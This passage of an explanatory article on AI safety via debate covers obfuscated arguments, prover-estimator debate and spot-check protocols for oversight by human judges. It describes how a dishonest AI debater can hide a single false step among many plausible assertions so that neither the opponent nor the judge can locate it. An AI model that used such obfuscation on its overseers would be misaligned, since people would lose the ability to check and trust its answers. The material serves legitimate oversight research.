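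The model also assumes that for each of the AI oracle's answers, some longer procedure that consults only the human oracle gives the same result.

Suppose Alice's argument has *t* steps, each of which relies on the AI oracle, and it takes *t* human-checkable steps to reproduce each of the oracle's answers. A full transcript would then have *t*² steps. A recursive debate goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out her argument in *t* steps, using the AI oracle's answers.
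2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into *t* steps that people could check.
4. Bob names one of these.
5. The judge checks it with at most one query to a person.

Alice writes 2*t* steps instead of *t*². If *t* is a million, that is two million steps instead of a trillion. If AI knowledge has *k* layers, each of which can be explained in terms of the layer below, the debate takes about *k* × *t* steps instead of *t*ᵏ.

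If the AI oracle can answer every question in Alice's argument, Bob can find any false step by comparing its answers with hers. But Alice can build an argument from questions to which the oracle answers "I don't know", and answer each one yes or no anyway. In the worst case, exactly one of her *t* answers is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob then has to expand the steps one after another, and each expansion takes *t* steps. This can take *t*² steps in total, so recursion doesn't reduce the work.

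An argument like this, which both debaters may know to be wrong somewhere, is an obfuscated argument.

### A number that is not prime

The standard example, in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), comes from cryptography. Alice claims that a very large number *x* is prime, but *x* is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows.

Both debaters can quickly find out that she is wrong. If *x* is an odd prime, dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by *x* leaves a remainder of 1. For *x* = 91 the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing that it is 7 × 13. Refined versions of this test work within seconds on numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers can be far beyond any existing computer.

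Alice defends her claim by dividing the possible factors into intervals and saying that no interval contains a factor. She only has to go up to the square root of *x*, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than that. For 91, she could use the intervals 2 to 5 and 6 to 9, and Bob would soon find the 7. But suppose *x* is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a challenge to codebreakers. About 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers lie below its square root, and exactly one of Alice's intervals contains a factor.

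If Alice keeps halving the range and Bob guesses which half to pursue, his chance of guessing correctly in all of the first 30 rounds is about one in a billion. Narrowing the range to a single number would take around a thousand rounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety research, notes that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random.

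The leaf claim would be easy to judge, since if Bob could name a factor, a computer would confirm it with one division. The debate fails because neither debater can find a factor to show the judge. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem, where Bob has unlimited computing power and can work out the factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob can present a short proof that the primality test is reliable, and point out that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If Alice can't find a mistake, the proof is probably sound, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They worry more about arguments in ordinary English, where this difference is harder to see.

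### Physics debates between people

They had come across such arguments in the OpenAI experiments that also led to cross-examination. The debaters were researchers and contractors who understood the physics, and Barnes sometimes played both sides. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need little mathematics but confuse most people. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of its members could explain why the toys behaved as they did in videos.

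According to Barnes and colleagues, the debaters at first took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters for online crowdworkers to judge. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. It dropped this plan, partly because the crowdworkers rushed. From then on, the team revised the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win.

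In the revised format, both debaters supported their answers with a few short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on its last round. Besides cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano list these changes:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters dodged criticism | Each round deals with one claim and one objection |
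| Claims were true one by one but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| It was unclear what made some statements "true" | The judge picks the better of two answers |
| A debater could return to the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Debaters were unsure of some claims | Debaters state probabilities and a formula scores them |
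| The answer to one question depended on another | Debaters answer each question on the assumption that the earlier answers are right |
| The wording of a puzzle was ambiguous | Someone who can't see the debate explains what the puzzle means |

The scoring formula stops debaters from gaining by overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win went to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. The formula also accounts for how far apart the two probabilities are. When the claim is false, the honest debater has given that outcome 200 times the probability the dishonest one did, and scores enough in these rare cases to come out ahead on average.

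The penalty for choosing a topic works on a similar principle. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research, Barnes explained that an honest debater can take the penalty several times on the way to a mistake and still come out ahead, because the reward for winning is larger than the penalties combined. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps taking penalties and never finds a mistake. But this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

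The judges were still laypeople. The team accepted only crowdworkers who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and missed at least one easy physics problem, so that the puzzles would be hard for them. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders who were good at deception to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, paid $30 an hour, and the judges would have five minutes to assess the last round. If the rules held up in a small pilot, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

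### The arguments that the rules could not stop

An early sign of trouble was a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, playing both sides, was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

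By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published three examples, about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument supports a wrong answer with a few claims, supports each of those with further claims, and so on. Nothing at the early branches showed which side contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easier way to find it than looking at every claim.

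Barnes and Christiano also published parts of two honest arguments, and these were no simpler. One contained around 30 claims even though less than half of it was written out. At the points where it ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

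One recipe for an obfuscated argument starts with a wrong answer. The dishonest debater looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about an even chance of being true because the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends each statement in the same way.

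Alice can hide a mistake by defending a false claim F with two assertions. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F, where "X ⇒ Y" means "X implies Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of her two assertions is false, but Bob doesn't know which.

Alice can then split each assertion again. To defend A, she picks another fifty-fifty statement B and asserts

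B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. She defends A ⇒ F in the same way with a third statement. She now has four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false.

### What the experiments measured

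*Debate update* does not report win rates for obfuscated arguments or how many debates included them. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce them reliably. The team had written a number of them and judged, from looking at them, that a person with practice could become good at writing them. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince others that the problem exists.

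The team also did little to test how hard the flaws were to find. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the mistakes, and the answer was "not systematically". A physicist who comes to an argument fresh might find a flaw that the small team that wrote it could not. But AI systems might be much better than people at writing such arguments.

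Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2025 that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, and took this as a sign that debates may tend towards it. A few examples written by people who were looking for ways to break their own rules are weak evidence for that, but they do show that the problem also occurs outside cryptography.

### Why Bob can't just say there is an error somewhere

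If Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is wrong, he could ask the judge to reject her argument without saying which step is false. But if this were enough to win, a dishonest Bob could use it against any long argument, even a correct one. An honest Alice with a thousand correct steps would have to go through all of them to refute him. The judge therefore has to give up either completeness for long arguments, by accepting the general objection, or soundness, by ignoring it.

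Checking a few steps at random is unlikely to distinguish an obfuscated argument from a sound one, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument passes. If one of 1,024 assertions is false, checking 100 of them at random finds it less than 10% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires checking 922. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks could have both debaters write out everything and let a model trained to imitate human judges look for mistakes.

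In the primality debate, Bob could defend himself by explaining why a mistake in his own proof would be easy to find. In other debates, the honest side may not know how easy its mistakes would be to find, or may know it only from experience that it can't pass on. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, an argument based on forces can look suspicious to someone who has learned that arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a lay judge is in the same position for most subjects.

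Long and awkward arguments aren't always dishonest. An honest physicist may need many small steps to justify an intuition to a lay judge. Mistakes in sincere arguments can also go unnoticed for a long time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

In practice, an obfuscated argument may produce a draw instead of a dishonest win. Buhl and colleagues describe it as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. In the interview with Filan, Barnes was as worried about draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw can't be used to train anything.

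Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about the PSPACE and NEXP results, which assume debaters of unlimited power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they argued, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and has a small chance of error. MA covers arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full, so exploring a huge argument along a single path no longer helps. Li and colleagues write that the original promise of debate for highly complex problems remained in doubt even after doubly-efficient debate.

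### Testing Alice on problems with planted answers

Alice's obfuscated argument depends on her pretending to know the answers to questions that neither debater can answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way for Bob to expose this. In the primality debate, he secretly picks two primes, multiplies them to get *y*, and gives *y* to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He asks the copy whether a particular interval contains a factor of *y*. If it says no and one of his primes is in that interval, he can show the prime to the judge and win.

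In the full protocol, Bob can either name a false step in Alice's argument, as before, or pose a problem with a planted answer. If the fresh copy answers yes or no, Bob may continue the debate on the planted problem. If it answers "I don't know", he has to name a step in the original argument.

Bob must be able to create problems that he can answer but the AI oracle can't, and Alice must be unable to distinguish them from the problems in the real debate. If Bob picks his primes slightly differently from whoever created *x*, the copy may notice and answer "I don't know".

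Some problems don't allow planted answers. Suppose the task is to find a string *w* such that the hash of *x* and *w* is all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would have to find such a *w* himself, which is the hard problem he was trying to avoid. If the task is instead to find a *w* that makes the hash equal a given string *y*, he can pick *w* first and calculate *y* from it. The two tasks look almost the same, but he can plant an answer only when he can choose the target. It is even less clear how he could plant the answer to a question about how courts will treat a new kind of clause.

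A reader raised a more basic objection, that the fresh copy could always answer "I don't know". The copy can tell that it doesn't know the factors of *y*, so it has no reason to guess. That answer doesn't prove that Alice is lying about *x*, because she might know the factors of *x* but not those of *y*, perhaps because she created *x* herself.

The reply in the same discussion was that Bob would need some guarantee that the planted problems are about as hard as the real ones. If Alice kept answering "I don't know" to planted problems of equal difficulty, that would be evidence that she doesn't know the answers in the real debate either. But nobody knew how to state such a guarantee in a useful form. According to the reply, a different protocol with better properties was coming, and prover-estimator debate followed in 2025.

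### How often the problem might arise

In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in certain circumstances that a judge or a protocol could recognise. To hide a mistake, the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many small claims, so that none of them looks doubtful. This is easy with intervals that might contain a factor, but in other cases it may often be hard, and the debaters may know that. Barnes proposed testing this by trying to write an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself and, if that proved difficult, looking for the reason.

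Barnes also saw a difficulty with this idea, because models often rely on patterns in their training data that are hard to check step by step. Even then, a lie may be hard to keep up. If a model has learned to translate a language just by reading a lot of text in it, a false translation might soon contradict other things the model says.

The reply to Barnes distinguished weak obfuscation from the kind in the primality example. When someone asks for the best holiday or the best design, Alice can offer the best option she has found so far, knowing that more searching would probably find a better one. Bob can usually beat her with more computing time, so the judge can test an answer by checking whether it changes when the other side has more resources. With RSA-2048, Bob could have a thousand times more computing power and still not find a factor, because partial progress doesn't point to one.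 To rule out obfuscation in general, theorists would have to prove that such wide gaps between the computing power Bob has and what he needs occur only in problems with extra structure he can exploit.

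## Prover-estimator debate

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument when he has to name the false step, because nobody knows which one it is. In prover-estimator debate, he instead estimates how likely each step is to be true, and Alice, who wrote the steps, decides where the debate continues. If one of a thousand steps is false, Bob can give each step a 0.1% chance of being the false one, and Alice gains nothing on average unless she knows more than he does about which step it is.

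Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. Their main theorem contained an error, and they released a corrected version with additional co-authors in July 2026. The correction changed the definition of a stable argument, the kind an honest Alice needs to win. It also raised the theorem's bound on how much computation Bob may need.

### One round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Suppose they debate whether caffeine improves exam results, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority of nine published trials. Alice says that caffeine helps. Bob states how likely he thinks that is, and Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe each round as follows:

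1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims. Here there are nine, each of the form "this trial is sound and found an improvement".
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. He can make an estimate depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

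Because the parties have agreed on a majority vote, Bob's estimates for the nine trials imply a probability for the claim about caffeine. The judge compares this with the probability Bob gave earlier. If Bob first said 40% and his estimates for the trials imply 90%, he has contradicted himself by 50 percentage points. Alice earns an amount proportional to 0.5 if she said that 40% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. If she said it was about right, she neither earns nor loses anything.

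In the last round, a person judges the leaf claim. Alice gains or loses reward in proportion to the gap between Bob's estimate and the person's verdict, again depending on whether she named the right direction. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies any details of the argument the person needs, so Alice can't invent details to suit the claim on which the debate ended.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives to her answer. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so Bob loses much more for a contradiction near the end than for the same contradiction at the beginning.

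### Why hiding an error stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that Bob's estimate is too low. If a person decided it at once, she would gain 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the remaining case:

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

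Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. If she splits the chosen subclaim into another 1,000 and hides the error again, each new subclaim has about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Bob's estimates are then even closer to the truth for almost any subclaim she could choose.

Bob's estimates must also be consistent. Suppose the conclusion is true exactly when all ten subclaims are true, and Bob has said it is certainly false. If he gave each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the conclusion would be true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which contradicts what he said. To keep the 90% estimates, he has to say that exactly one subclaim is false, so that if the first nine turn out to be true, the tenth must be false. The rules therefore let his estimates depend on earlier answers.

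Bob can therefore defend himself in the primality debate without finding a factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more ordinary example, in which a programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be confident that the function contains bugs even though nobody, including the programmer, knows where they are. The earlier rules required the reviewer to point to a bug, but prover-estimator debate requires only a reasonable estimate of where the bugs might be.

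### How an honest Alice gets paid

Now suppose Alice is right. Six of the nine trials are sound and found an improvement, but Bob says there is no chance that most of them did. Alice says his estimate is too low. If Bob then gives honest estimates for the individual trials, he contradicts himself and Alice wins. To stay consistent, he has to lie about the individual trials as well.

Bob can keep those lies fairly small. Two of the six favourable trials would have to fail for the majority to change, so he can say that exactly two have failed and that every pair is equally likely. Each of the six then has a one-in-three chance of having failed, so Bob is wrong by only 33 percentage points about each trial, though he is wrong by 100 about the main claim. He can't make all six errors smaller than this, because spreading two failures over six trials always leaves some trial with at least a one-in-three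 chance.

A subclaim's marginal probability is its probability averaged over all possible answers to the other subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's marginal probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the main claim is within ρ × ε of the truth. With six favourable trials out of nine, ρ = 3.

Li and colleagues use a larger example, in which two thirds of the published studies on a question agree. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the agreeing studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If 50 studies out of 99 agree, a single error reverses the result and ρ is 50. For a chain of *q* steps that must all hold, ρ is *q*. Complexity theorists already knew this quantity as fractional block sensitivity.

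The value of ρ determines how quickly the stakes have to grow. Let *e* be Bob's error about the current claim and *e*′ his largest error about a subclaim. Because the argument is ρ-stable, his estimates for the subclaims imply an error of at most ρ*e*′ about the current claim. He has therefore moved towards the truth by at least

*e* − ρ*e*′,

and Alice earns at least this much in the round. Alice then continues with the subclaim where Bob's error is *e*′. If the stakes there are ρ times as high, that error is worth ρ*e*′ in terms of the current round's stakes, which is exactly what Bob held back.

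This continues until the last round, when the person gives a verdict and Bob has no smaller claims left to spread his error over. By then, Alice has earned at least *e* times the opening stake, where *e* is now Bob's error about the original question. If the payment at the start is 1 − *e* times the opening stake, her total is at least one full opening stake, however Bob divides up his lies. With ρ = 3 and five rounds of splitting, the final stake must be 3⁵ = 243 times the opening one.

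### Errors that come together

The 2025 version defined stability with conditional probabilities. It considered only cases in which Bob's estimate for each subclaim was within ε of the truth after every possible sequence of earlier answers. If he gives each of the six favourable trials a 1% chance of having failed, whatever happened with the others, the chance that two or more failed is only about 0.15%. Under this definition, errors could shrink from subclaims to the claim they support, and the 2025 theorem relied on arguments in which they at least halved.

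Bob can also lie by saying that all six trials hold with probability 97%, and that a random pair of them fails together with probability 3%. Each trial still fails with probability 3% × 2/6 = 1%, but the majority now fails 3% of the time, about twenty times as often as before.

The conditional definition doesn't cover this strategy, because one of Bob's estimates is far from the truth. Once one trial has failed, he gives each of the other five a one-in-five chance of having failed too. But the debate reaches that estimate only when a trial fails, which is rare, so Alice seldom has a chance to exploit it. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, so it covers errors that occur together.

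This makes the requirement stricter. If the answer depends on the subclaims at all, ρ can't be below 1, because Bob can put all the errors in the same rare cases. Even when all nine trials agree, ρ is 9/5 = 1.8, because five of them would have to fail to change the majority.

### What the theorems promise

Theorem 6.1 compares what Alice can earn by being honest with what she can earn otherwise. Let *w* be the minimum that an honest Alice can secure. The theorem has two parts:

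- **Completeness.** If a question has a stable decomposition and Alice can answer every subclaim in it, she has an honest strategy that earns about *w* or more on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to *w* times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance η. Bob's strategy needs more computing than Alice's, but only by a bounded factor.

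If Alice answers 90% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob limits her reward to about 0.9*w* + η. She could get about *w* by answering all of them correctly, so honesty gives her a higher reward as long as η is well below a tenth of *w*.

Only the completeness guarantee depends on stability. Even if a dishonest Alice splits her claims as delicately as she likes, into subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob can still keep her reward low. Brown-Cohen and Irving summarise this as stability being required for usefulness but not for safety. When a question has no stable argument, the risk is that Alice can't win with the right answer.

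If *w* is tiny compared with the largest stakes, developers have to run many training debates before honesty visibly affects Alice's score. In the 2025 version, *w* was about 1/*n* for a question of length *n*, so the effect would show after roughly *n* debates. If Bob instead picked steps at random from a full argument of *n*³ steps, he might need about *n*³ debates to find a single flaw.

Completeness also requires Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving explained in the discussion of the 2025 post that without this condition, Alice could rewrite the question in the algebraic form used for IP = PSPACE. The rewritten question would have plenty of independent evidence for its answer and would count as stable, but neither debater could evaluate that evidence.

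Theorem 6.2 concerns where training might end up. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy, anticipating the other's best reply, and the other then plays that reply. Here Alice commits first. If nearly all questions have stable decompositions that she can answer, then she answers all but a small fraction of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind.

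Developers could in principle use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked. If her reward is close to *w* against the best possible Bob, most of her answers must be right. But her reward can also be high because Bob is weak, so developers would need separate evidence that Bob's estimates were good.

### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the example with one false subclaim in a thousand, it is obvious which estimates Bob should give. But soundness requires good estimates against every strategy Alice might use, including ones where the errors follow a complicated pattern. The proof shows that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

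A weather forecaster can make good forecasts without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow. If it rains on 30% of the days given a "30% chance of rain", and a critic can't tell in advance which of those days will be wet, the critic can't make money by betting against the forecasts. Bob's estimates need to be good in the same sense, with Alice as the critic.

The proof constructs Bob's estimates step by step. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers to the subclaims the same probability. The proof then checks whether any test built from Alice's strategy gives a different average result on the true answers than on answers drawn at random from Bob's estimates. If one does, Alice might be able to exploit it, so Bob shifts his estimates to reduce the difference.

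Each shift brings the estimates closer to the truth, and the distance to cover is limited, so the process ends after a limited number of shifts. At that point, no test built from Alice's strategy works. Her choice of where to continue and in which direction Bob is wrong can serve as such a test, so it can no longer earn her more than a tiny amount on average. The method is a form of online gradient descent, a standard machine learning technique for correcting a prediction a little at a time. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the corrections as coming from playing Alice against herself.

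Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because finding each shift requires comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but not how to find him. Once found, he would not need the true answers and would only need to consult Alice's strategy a limited number of times.

### The cost of the estimates

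Because Bob consults Alice's strategy, the theorem measures his costs relative to hers. For *q* subclaims per round, they include the factor

*q* × 2³*ᵠ*,

where the exponent is three times *q*. The factor is exponential because Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers, and there are 2*ᵠ* of those. For nine trials there are 512 combinations, and the factor is 9 × 512³ = 1,207,959,552, or about 1.2 billion. If Alice needed one second to do her part, this factor alone would give Bob about 38 years of work. In the 2025 version, the power of two was 2²*ᵠ*, and the factor for nine trials was about 2.4 million.

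| Subclaims | Number that are true | ρ for a majority vote | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 163,840 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | About 1.2 billion |
| 99 | 66 | About 3.9 | About 2.5 × 10⁹¹ |

Bob also needs more computation as the precision required of him increases. In the 2025 proof, reducing the allowance η to a tenth of its value requires a hundred times as much computation, and η has to be smaller than *w*, which is already small when there are many rounds.

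The theorem can therefore cover only arguments with a few subclaims at each level. The bound is useless for an argument that rests on 99 studies, even if that argument is very sturdy. Alice would have to arrange the studies in small groups, which would add rounds and let Bob's errors shrink further before a person sees the leaf claim.

These numbers are worst-case upper bounds. Against the simplest kind of obfuscation, Bob only has to divide 1 by *q*. Trained language models can also estimate probabilities without listing every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether Bob needs this much computation in the worst case, but they have no matching lower bound.

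### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 1,000 steps. Bob claims that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. Bob's estimates are consistent, and Alice can't point to any step where he is off by more than 0.001. Unless the stakes grow a thousandfold with each round, she can't win back what she lost through Bob's lie about the conclusion.

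Prover-estimator debate therefore gives up completeness for delicate arguments and keeps it for stable ones, even when they are too long to write out.

Many important arguments are delicate. A lease is sound only if all 20,100 answers about its clauses are favourable, so an honest Alice who defends a sound lease in the obvious way has ρ = 20,100. If she argues that a lease with one bad clause is unsound, she has ρ = 1, because Bob can't change the conclusion without lying about that clause. The protocol therefore works better when Alice points out a decisive flaw than when she argues that there are none.

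For mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the proof-checking language Lean. Once Lean has checked a proof, Bob can't cast doubt on any of its steps, however long and delicate it is. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Lean also doesn't help with a lease, since no computer can check whether a tenant would find a clause clear.

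Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for questions that depend on human judgment. Scientists who pool the results of several studies routinely leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, readers have good reason to doubt the conclusion, since any one study might be flawed.

Alice may be able to make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the conditional definition of stability, a stable version of an argument exists whenever each human judgment in it has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. The construction takes majority votes over the evidence, a method John von Neumann used in the 1950s to design reliable machines with unreliable parts. Under the marginal definition, voting on each step separately is not enough to make a long chain stable, because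 Bob can claim that the errors occur together.

The judge would also have to know that the evidence is independent. Five caffeine trials that used the same faulty exam provide less evidence than five independent trials. Asking people about each trial wouldn't reveal the problem unless somebody also asked how the trials were related. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can reliably tell if they are independent.

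### How much the protocol changes

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, replied to the 2025 post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether the problem affects methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with the comment.

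Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues, asked Barnes to explain and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might have known all along that obfuscation was a problem only for completeness, or might think that the mere existence of a small enough Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples in the original 2020 post, and that the problem had always been about completeness. The post had asked how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

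Barnes's point holds for the physics arguments of 2020, in which one mistake among many claims could overturn the answer. But a judge who ignored every long argument would also reject the sturdy ones. The protocol lets Alice win with sturdy arguments even when Bob can't locate errors. How useful this is depends on how many of the questions people care about have such arguments.

In the first comment, Barnes also returned to the hope that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice or that a protocol could detect them. They might be rare, for example, because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If a protocol could detect when debaters can easily tell which part of an argument contains a flaw, it could accept even long, delicate arguments.

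In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition used at the time excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes also noted that stability trades off against length, so what matters is how quickly the judge learns which debater is dishonest.

Irving and Barnes agreed that experiments were needed. Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and wanted datasets that test for it directly. Barnes preferred a few careful trials, with well-trained judges who have to reach the right answer almost every time, to large trials that look for a small improvement on a baseline.

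Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case, which also makes the question a good test.

### A first attempt at training

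In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two language models to play the game. They used small models from Meta's Llama family, mostly with one billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Instead of relying on human judgment, they had stronger commercial models check the claims several times and took the majority answer. They updated the estimator, Bob, after every batch of debates and the prover, Alice, after every fifth batch, so that Bob could adapt to Alice.

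Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and did no better.

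Guan and Hou say this does not refute the theory. They call the failures structural and attribute them to a mismatch between the incentives the theorems describe and what training can find. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly or read a long passage. They also kept the debates short and included no hidden flaws, so they did not test the protocol against obfuscation.

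Their training also differed from the protocol in how many answers it needed. The estimator learned by comparing its estimates with the stronger models' answers to the subclaims, whereas the protocol requires a verdict on only one leaf claim per debate. If people had to supply all those answers, the method would lose most of the saving in human effort that makes debate attractive.

### A different Bob for every Alice

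The theorems hold only if Bob knows what Alice knows. A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the paper assumes both can use the same problem-solving methods, as two copies of one model could. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or everything she has read, she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

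Even when Alice and Bob are equally capable, no single strategy for Bob works against every strategy Alice might use. The proof constructs his estimates from tests based on one particular strategy of hers. If she changes her strategy, those estimates may no longer be good enough, and Bob has to learn again. Li and colleagues point out that Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, Bob can follow the same honest strategy against any opponent.

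The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on some questions, as long as Alice can't tell which ones and her gains and losses cancel out. The judge's rewards therefore encourage Alice to answer correctly in general, but the outcome of one debate doesn't show who was right.

Alice loses very little reward by lying rarely. If she answers one question in ten thousand falsely, the theorem's limit on her average reward falls by one ten-thousandth of *w*, and the allowance η can easily be larger than that. Users of a model that answers routine questions about contracts might accept one false answer in ten thousand, but they would have more reason to worry if Alice chose which answer was false.

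## Spot checks on arguments that tolerate errors, with and without an opponent

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs a new strategy for every Alice, and even a good strategy protects the judge only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that avoids both problems and works for the same stable arguments. Bob draws one of Alice's subclaims at random, with carefully chosen odds, instead of estimating anything, and the debate continues on that subclaim. When an argument tolerates errors, a false conclusion needs many false subclaims to support it, so a random draw has a fair chance of picking a false one.

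### Object or draw

The parties first agree on a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote, on a limit for ρ, and on a number of rounds *d*. Alice answers the question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must lead to what she said about the current claim, or she loses at once.
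2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the figure exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the leaf claim. Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that has to defend a statistical assumption it made in a social science research project. The parties accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can draw one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are bad, and has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of picking one that doesn't qualify.

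Suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. One false paper among them would reverse the result, and Bob's chance of drawing it could be as low as 2%. If the limit for ρ is 4, Bob objects and wins, even if all 50 papers are sound.

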